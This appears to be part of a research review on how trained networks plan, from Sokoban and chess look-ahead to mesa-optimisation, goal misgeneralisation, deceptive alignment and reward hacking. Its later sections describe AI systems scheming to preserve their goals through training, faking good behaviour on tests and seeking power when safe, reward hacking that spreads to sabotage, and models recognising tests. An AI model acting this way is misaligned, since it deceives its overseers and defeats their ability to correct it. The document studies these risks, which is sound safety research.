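In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested another DRC on harder levels. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps ahead. When the researchers changed the network's activity so that the probe gave a different direction, the agent's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases. The agent often did not follow directions that would have trapped the box. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative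 directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. A probe for the agent's own movements was also fairly accurate, but changing the activity to alter that probe's output worked in only 20.7% of cases by the same lenient measure.

The agent also sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. The decoded plans improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and making the agent pause six times at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Walking in circles most likely gives the network more time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compared several complete plans by their value, but they had little confidence in this result.

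### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced the mechanism through the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that probes were unnecessary because individual channels of the hidden state hold the plan. Each channel is a grid of numbers that matches the board. For example, a channel for "right" is active at the squares from which a box will move right.

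The researchers identified 59 of these path channels and erased what they had stored from the previous step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Changing the channels directly also controlled the agent better than changing the output of the earlier probes:

| What the researchers changed | Success for box movements | Success for agent movements |
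|---|---|---|
| The output of a linear probe | 82.5% | 20.7% |
| The path channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |

The network builds its plan in roughly four steps:

1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent activate path channels at or next to them.
2. Other weights extend each path a little at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and favour straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights spread back along a blocked path, so that it fades and another can replace it.
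4. Where two paths conflict, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the strongest remains.

The extension weights encode how each move changes a position, so they are part of a model of the environment. The network uses them to construct its plans, whereas the theorem could not show that a network uses the information it contains. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

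The task explains why the network prefers short routes, but it would have been hard to predict from the task how the network produces this preference. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the activity does not depend on a path's length, so long paths don't get a lower value. The network generally chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found the extension weights and the competition between directions in four networks trained with other random seeds. They describe the original network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

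### Chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with no recurrence. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and gives a probability for every legal move.

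Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network scores a move using only the final activity at the squares where the move starts and lands, so they predicted that it would also store future moves on their squares. This prediction from the architecture was partly right. The landing square of the third move was very important, but they found no similar effect for the opponent's reply, the second move.

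To measure this, they used interchange interventions, replacing the network's activity at one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered board. Doing this in layer 10 at the landing square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, averaged only 0.55.

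One attention head often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Zeroing the single attention value between those two squares reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing all the head's other 4,095 values. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

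Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead and followed only one line of play in each. Their results therefore show that the network looks ahead in some positions, but not that it compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides evidence that the network does consider several lines. In some positions the network processes information about the board up to seven moves ahead, but this behaviour varies greatly between positions.

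### When look-ahead does not decide the move

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) asked which move the same network would play if its calculation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 such positions, 87.3% of which involved a sacrifice.

Look-ahead was still working in these positions. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and interventions on its landing square still affected the probability of the correct first move. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because with the same steering the network also solved 34.4% of a separate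 group of puzzles whose solutions had never appeared at any layer. The steering may work partly by making the network more aggressive in general.

The training objective favoured the correct moves over the safe ones. When Sandmann and colleagues ran these positions through the search that generates Leela's training data, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. The positions probably never occurred in training, so the network played cautiously, as suits ordinary games. An analyst could have predicted both the objective and the look-ahead correctly and still predicted the wrong move.

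### Task or architecture

Both games gave reason to expect that a network would learn to plan. In Sokoban, a short-sighted move can make a level unsolvable, and tactical chess positions often depend on what happens two or three moves later. The chess network was also trained on data that an earlier Leela system had produced using explicit search, so it was learning to reproduce the conclusions of a search. Even so, a large collection of rules about the current position was a serious alternative, and Jenner and colleagues treated which of the two the network had learned as an open question.

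Planning does not require recurrence, since the chess network has none. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also found that a Sokoban network without recurrence represented a plan that influenced its moves, but most of their other main findings about DRC did not carry over to it. The task therefore seems to explain why a network forms a plan, while the architecture has more influence on how the plan forms. DRC can extend a path a little further each time it runs its layers, which explains why extra time helps. The chess network has to fit its look-ahead into a fixed 15 layers for each move.

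## Deceptive and goal-directed algorithms: predicting motives from training

The Sokoban and chess networks plan, and the purpose of their plans is fairly clear in both games. When a system can plan in many kinds of situations, training may not determine its goal, just as training does not always determine which algorithm a network learns. People who worry about advanced AI want to predict that goal before anyone relies on the system.

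### Systems with their own objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced most of the vocabulary. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is also an optimiser, since it searches for weights that score well on a base objective, such as the reward in a game. If the trained network is itself an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its objective the mesa-objective.

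Behaviour alone cannot show that something is an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. The Sokoban network is a better candidate for an optimiser because researchers traced its planning through the weights, although they found no sign that it compares whole plans by scoring them.

Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward, so reward alone cannot favour one goal over the other. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere. They expected this to be common, because many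 objectives fit the training data and some will usually be simpler than the intended one.

### Goal misgeneralisation in games

Experiments soon produced behaviour of this kind. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards them only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

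Their formal definition requires a low reward and

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

where τ is the observed behaviour. The left side is its probability if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. The right side is its probability if the system is following a fixed policy without a goal. This is a test of behaviour, so it does not show that the agent contains an objective. A simple habit of moving right could look the same.

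Agents trained this way can show almost no tendency to seek the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected it in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training fixed most of the problem. Langosco and colleagues saw a great improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level was enough for agents to find them throughout it. But a maze agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept using that location as a guide until the cheese was placed across quite a large area. How much variety an agent needs is therefore hard to predict from the task.

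Other researchers had suggested some of these tests, so the general prediction that goals could misgeneralise preceded the results. Predicting which goal an agent would learn was harder. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in the training task makes colour matter more than shape.

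### Deceptive alignment

Moving the coin worked because the agents' mistake then reduced their reward. Hubinger and colleagues also described a case, which they called deceptive alignment, where a wrong goal would not reduce reward in training. Later writers often call it scheming.

Their example is an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It plays five games, and training can change its weights only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first game, training replaces its objective with A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two games, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the other three. An agent that knows all this can therefore reach B more often by going to A until training ends.

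Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The system's objective extends beyond the next change to its weights.
2. The system knows that training selects for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The system expects the threat of modification to end.

The CoinRun agents presumably met none of these conditions. For more capable systems, Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers the second likely, at least if they do real tasks and can find out what kind of systems they are. He is much less sure that they would have long-term goals, or that scheming would be a good way to pursue those goals.

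The difficulty for prediction is that several kinds of system can earn the same high reward. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, discuss an "honest test" that could separate some of them. Developers credibly offer a system high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. The likely results are:

| System | Aim | Behaviour in training | Honest test | After deployment |
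|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest system | The intended task | Performs well | Refuses | Continues with the task |
| Reward-seeker | Reward itself | Performs well | Accepts | Probably pursues reward or something close to it |
| Schemer | A long-term goal of its own | Performs well | Refuses, to avoid detection | Seeks power when it seems safe |

The test can expose a reward-seeker, but an honest system and a competent schemer would both refuse. Studying the task, data and reward more closely does not help predict which of the three systems training will produce, because all three fit them. Any such prediction depends on the inductive bias of training.

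### High and low path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which the final solution depends on accidents of the training run. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argued that deception is the likely outcome whether path dependence is high or low. In both cases he assumes that what the trainers want is fairly complicated, and that training is varied enough for the system to understand it exactly.

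When path dependence is high, the route matters. Early in training, a system picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right in CoinRun. It also learns about the world, including how training works. Each improvement to the rough goals brings a smaller gain in reward than the last, so the system's knowledge of what its trainers want gets ahead of the goals that guide its actions. Training can close this gap in three ways:

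- It can perfect the goals before the system learns about training.
- It can replace them with an instruction to do whatever the trainers want.
- It can turn them into long-term goals, so that a system that already understands training has its own reason to perform well.

Hubinger considers the last route the shortest, because the system's existing ability to plan is enough to complete it. Once a system is scheming, every long-term goal leads to the same good behaviour, so training creates no pressure to correct the goal.

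Carlsmith raises several problems with this story. Each small step of training has to reduce the error, but making a goal slightly more long-term may not help with that. Early training also rewards systems for performing well without scheming, which should leave their goals near the intended task or near reward. If their motives are many entangled habits instead of one separate goal, making them long-term could take many changes. And if the content of a schemer's goal does not affect its reward, the goal could drift during training, in which case behaving well would not protect it.

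When path dependence is low, every run ends with much the same solution, whatever happened earlier. Hubinger leaned slightly towards this view and gave grokking as evidence, since networks that grok eventually reach an exact solution. Grokking is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks that learn modular addition use different frequencies in different runs. These differences hardly matter for Hubinger's question, which is how systems behave outside training. The language models trained to track permutations are a better test, because GPT-2 models could learn either of two mechanisms that failed differently on longer sequences. Path dependence therefore varies with the task and the architecture, and we can infer little from modular addition about how strong it is when a large AI system is trained. Carlsmith avoids the term because he thinks it combines several distinct properties.

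Under low path dependence, Hubinger compares the finished systems by simplicity and speed. He imagines each one as having a model of the world, a planning procedure and an objective. The first two have to be about equally good in every system, so the comparison depends on the objective. An honest system's objective has to match what the trainers want, while a schemer can have any long-term objective, including a very simple one.

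Training that favours fast algorithms also favours honest models, because a deceptive model has to work out repeatedly that good behaviour serves its goal. Hubinger doubts that this is enough to prevent deception. In one language experiment, networks only just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. He concludes that useful training will favour simple algorithms over fast ones. However, he expected that models trained only to predict text would not be deceptive, because their objective is simple.

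### Counting schemers

Carlsmith states the basic intuition as a counting argument. Few goals would lead an honest system or a reward-seeker to perform well in training, but a schemer could perform well with almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training should be more likely to produce one, other things equal.

He does not fully accept this version, because training might strongly favour one kind of system even if few systems of that kind are possible. He relies more on a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to rule it out. Overall, he estimated a chance of about 25% that a goal-directed system would be a schemer if it had somewhat more than human ability, understood its situation and had standard training on varied, long tasks.

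Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning predicts something false. They take a network trained on 992 problems in four-digit addition. There are 100,000,000 possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit all the training examples is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Only one of these functions is addition, and nearly all the others give nonsense on new problems. Judging by the count, we would predict that the network almost certainly fails to generalise, yet such networks do generalise. Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data but fail on new data. These networks are often close to the ones that normal training finds, but normal training avoids them. Belrose and Pope put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps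 0.1% or less.

Hubinger answered that nobody should count functions. Training selects a set of weights, which is more like a program, and many programs can compute the same function. If programs are L bits long and a behaviour takes k bits to specify, the other bits are free, and about

2^(L − k)

programs produce that behaviour. Suppose programs are 100 bits long, a general rule for addition takes 20 bits and a table of the training answers takes 60. Then 2^80 programs use the rule and 2^40 use the table, whatever they do on other problems. The rule is about a trillion times more common, so this way of counting correctly predicts generalisation.

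This reply defeats the comparison with overfitting, but it turns the counting argument into an argument about simplicity. Let g be the number of bits needed to specify an honest system's goal, and m the number needed for whatever extra machinery a schemer has. If everything else is the same, then

schemers / honest systems ≈ 2^(g − m).

Hubinger's case requires g to be large and m small. He expects g to grow with the complexity of the intended goal, while a schemer can use the planning ability that any capable system needs. But he says nobody knows how large the gap is, and mentions 10 bits and 10,000 bits as possibilities. With a gap of 10 bits, schemers would be about a thousand times more common, and he thinks fairly modest changes to training might overcome that. A gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different kind of training.

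Carlsmith gives a good reason to think g is small. A capable system needs concepts such as honesty to understand the world, whether or not it is honest. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes up at most a millionth of the total on average. A schemer has to represent honesty too, so an honest system needs extra capacity only to connect the concept to its motives. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs any advantage of a simpler goal.

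Belrose and Pope make the more fundamental objection that a trained network may have no separate part that holds a goal. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a classifier picks the plan it scores as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching harder for low scores might produce a plan to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, but it would not produce a plot to prevent lawsuits, even though the score looks like an internal objective. The system's behaviour depends on which plans the language model proposes as well as on the score. The example shows that an internal objective need not lead to long-term scheming, but it does not show that training will never produce a system with more coherent goals.

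A further problem is that the result of counting depends on how one describes the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's sides is:

- 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random;
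- 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord at right angles to it;
- 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

There is no correct answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord. For AI systems, training determines the choice, so studying training is the way to improve the estimate. One reader objected that safe goals would be rare under almost any reasonable description. The essay's author replied that most of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse might produce one without legs, yet evolution has made legs common.

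We should put little trust in complexity estimates that nobody has checked against trained networks, though none of this proves that scheming is unlikely. Even for in-context learning, where researchers could write out both candidate strategies as short programs, they had to adjust their measure of complexity after seeing what the networks did. Nobody can yet write out an honest system and a schemer in that way.

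### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris start from the effects of behaviour and don't count possible goals. They define a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI system that influences its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens patterns that cause actions leading to reward, so a pattern should become more influential if the actions it causes lead to its own selection.

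To work out which patterns those are, they draw a causal graph of training. For an AI system that writes code, a simplified version is:

actions → tests passed and score from a reward model → reward → influence in deployment → long-term outcomes

The reward model is another network that grades the code, and "influence in deployment" means that the pattern still affects behaviour when people use the finished system. Three kinds of motive can do equally well at getting themselves selected, and they aim at different points on this graph:

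- Fitness-seekers aim for influence in deployment or for something just before it, such as reward.
- Schemers aim for a long-term outcome and seek influence in deployment as a means to it.
- Kludges are combinations of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, which together produce behaviour that earns the most reward.

The intended motive may do worse than any of these other motives. If some tests contain mistakes, a system that tries to write correct code will fail them and earn less reward than one that tries to pass every test. Flawed rewards therefore select against the motive developers want. Developers can act on this prediction by fixing the tests or by changing their instructions to match what the tests reward.

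We cannot use the graph to predict which of the three kinds of motive a system will have, because all three produce the same behaviour in training. To distinguish between them, Mallen and Shlegeris turn to "implicit priors", a broad category that includes simplicity, speed, the number of possible motives and habits learned from text. Hubinger and Carlsmith had already discussed most of these. Mallen and Shlegeris also define a motive broadly enough to describe any behaviour, so their model excludes little without further assumptions.

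Its main advantage is that it makes those assumptions explicit. It also accounts for how rarely training finds the behaviour with the highest reward. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that many current models never learn some kinds of cheating because they never happened to try them during training. Motives can also depend on context. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, sometimes schemed to protect animal welfare in situations that involved it, but rarely schemed in general.

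Developers add another stage of selection when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike the results. This should remove many reward-seekers, but it could leave competent schemers, which are trying to pass the tests. Developers may also accidentally train a model to recognise tests, as Mallen and Shlegeris think happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They acknowledge that the model would be of little use if path dependence were strong. For example, a system punished early for one kind of cheating might never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. They have also come to place more weight on two processes that a graph of rewards does not show. One is an AI system's reflection on its own motives, which the original version said little about and which they later accepted might be the main cause of those motives. The other is cultural evolution, in which ideas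 spread between copies of a system through shared memory or messages.

### Changing the framing of a reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended, for example by tricking the tests that check a program. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks where it could use them. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other situations, including by attempting sabotage.

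They then tried a technique called inoculation prompting, changing the instructions during training to present cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that cheating against the developers' wishes strengthens a general tendency to misbehave, whereas cheating with permission is a way of following instructions.

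The coding tasks and the rewarded behaviour were essentially the same in both cases, so no one could have predicted the difference from those alone. They would also have needed to know what the model had learned from text about people who cheat. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working on longer tasks by itself. Mallen and Shlegeris cite this model as an example of a motive that depends on context.

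The study shows that developers can change how a model generalises without changing what they reward. This result is more useful for prediction than an estimate of how many schemers are possible. The study measured behaviour, so we can't tell from it whether the model had a stable goal.

### The motives a system starts with

Several researchers in 2026 tried to model how reinforcement learning would act on motives that a system already has. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) assumes that a system has several motives, each with some probability π of controlling its next action. If r is the average reward that a motive earns and r̄ is the system's overall average, then training changes the motive's strength θ at the rate

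π × (r − r̄).

The softmax function converts the strengths into probabilities, making each probability proportional to e^θ. An "aligned" motive and a "misaligned" one that earn the same reward have the same value of r − r̄, but the more common one grows faster because it controls more actions. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect.

The effect can be large. Suppose that an ineffective motive controls 90% of a system's actions at the start, an aligned one 6% and a misaligned one 4%. The ineffective motive earns no reward and the other two earn full reward. Under Geodesic's equation, the odds in favour of the aligned motive over the misaligned one rise from 1.5:1 to about 6:1 by the time the system succeeds 95% of the time. If the aligned and misaligned motives swap starting values, the odds end at about 6:1 in favour of the misaligned one. The success rate rises identically in both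 runs, so nobody could tell them apart from the reward alone.

Chance also matters when training uses small random samples of actions, as it does in practice. Two motives that start out equally common can end up with very different frequencies because one happened to control more of the first few sampled actions. This path dependence would make individual runs hard to predict.

A system that starts out mostly honest may still learn to cheat if cheating earns more. In another version of the model, honest work earned an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earned 1. When cheating was rare at the start, the system learned to work honestly first, but with enough further training it switched to cheating. To predict the outcome, an analyst would therefore need to know the starting motives, the rewards and the length of training.

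Geodesic notes that these simulations do not prove that large language models behave in the same way. It also describes an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who trained language models on mixtures of examples showing different patterns of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. The models' learning roughly matched the equations, and good behaviour in training could fail to carry over to new situations. But the researchers had deliberately trained those patterns into the models, so the experiment does not show which motives would arise on their own.

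*Physics of RL* (2026) uses another toy model to study when a system starts reasoning explicitly about reward. In each training environment, the system can either use a local skill or seek reward by thinking about what the grader will reward. In the simulations, adding more varied environments made reward-seeking more likely to win out, even when it was rarer at the start, because a local skill may help in only a few environments while reward-seeking can help in all of them.

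This suggests a limit to the remedy that worked in CoinRun. Variety in training makes narrow substitutes for the goal less useful, but it can favour any motive that works everywhere, including reward-seeking. This conclusion depends heavily on the simulations' assumptions that reasoning about reward brings an average advantage and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. The author says that some models have started reasoning about reward without anyone intending it, but presents the link with variety as a hypothesis that needs testing.

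### Comparison with modular addition

In modular addition, researchers could write the Clock and Pizza algorithms as formulas, look for the differences inside trained networks, and test those networks on every possible input. They still disagreed about whether some networks used one algorithm or two.

There is no equivalent formula for an honest system or a schemer. An investigator who found planning inside a language model would still have to establish what goal the plans served and whether the same goal guided the model in other situations. Hubinger points out that a schemer's weights don't have to contain a description of the behaviour its trainers want, because the schemer could work this out each time from what it knows about the world.

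Behavioural tests are also less informative, because a schemer might recognise a test and change its answers, which a modular-addition network cannot do. A real opportunity to take power would best distinguish a schemer from an honest system, but nobody can safely provide one. Simulated opportunities are useful only if the system cannot tell they are simulated. Hubinger therefore recommends inspecting systems early in training, while their goals are still rough and before they have any reason to hide those goals.

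Geodesic's emphasis on starting motives closely parallels He and colleagues' analysis of competing frequencies. But He's team knew every possible frequency and could calculate each one's strength before training began. To predict motives in the same way, researchers would need a list of candidate motives and a reliable way to measure how strongly each one influences a model before reinforcement learning starts.
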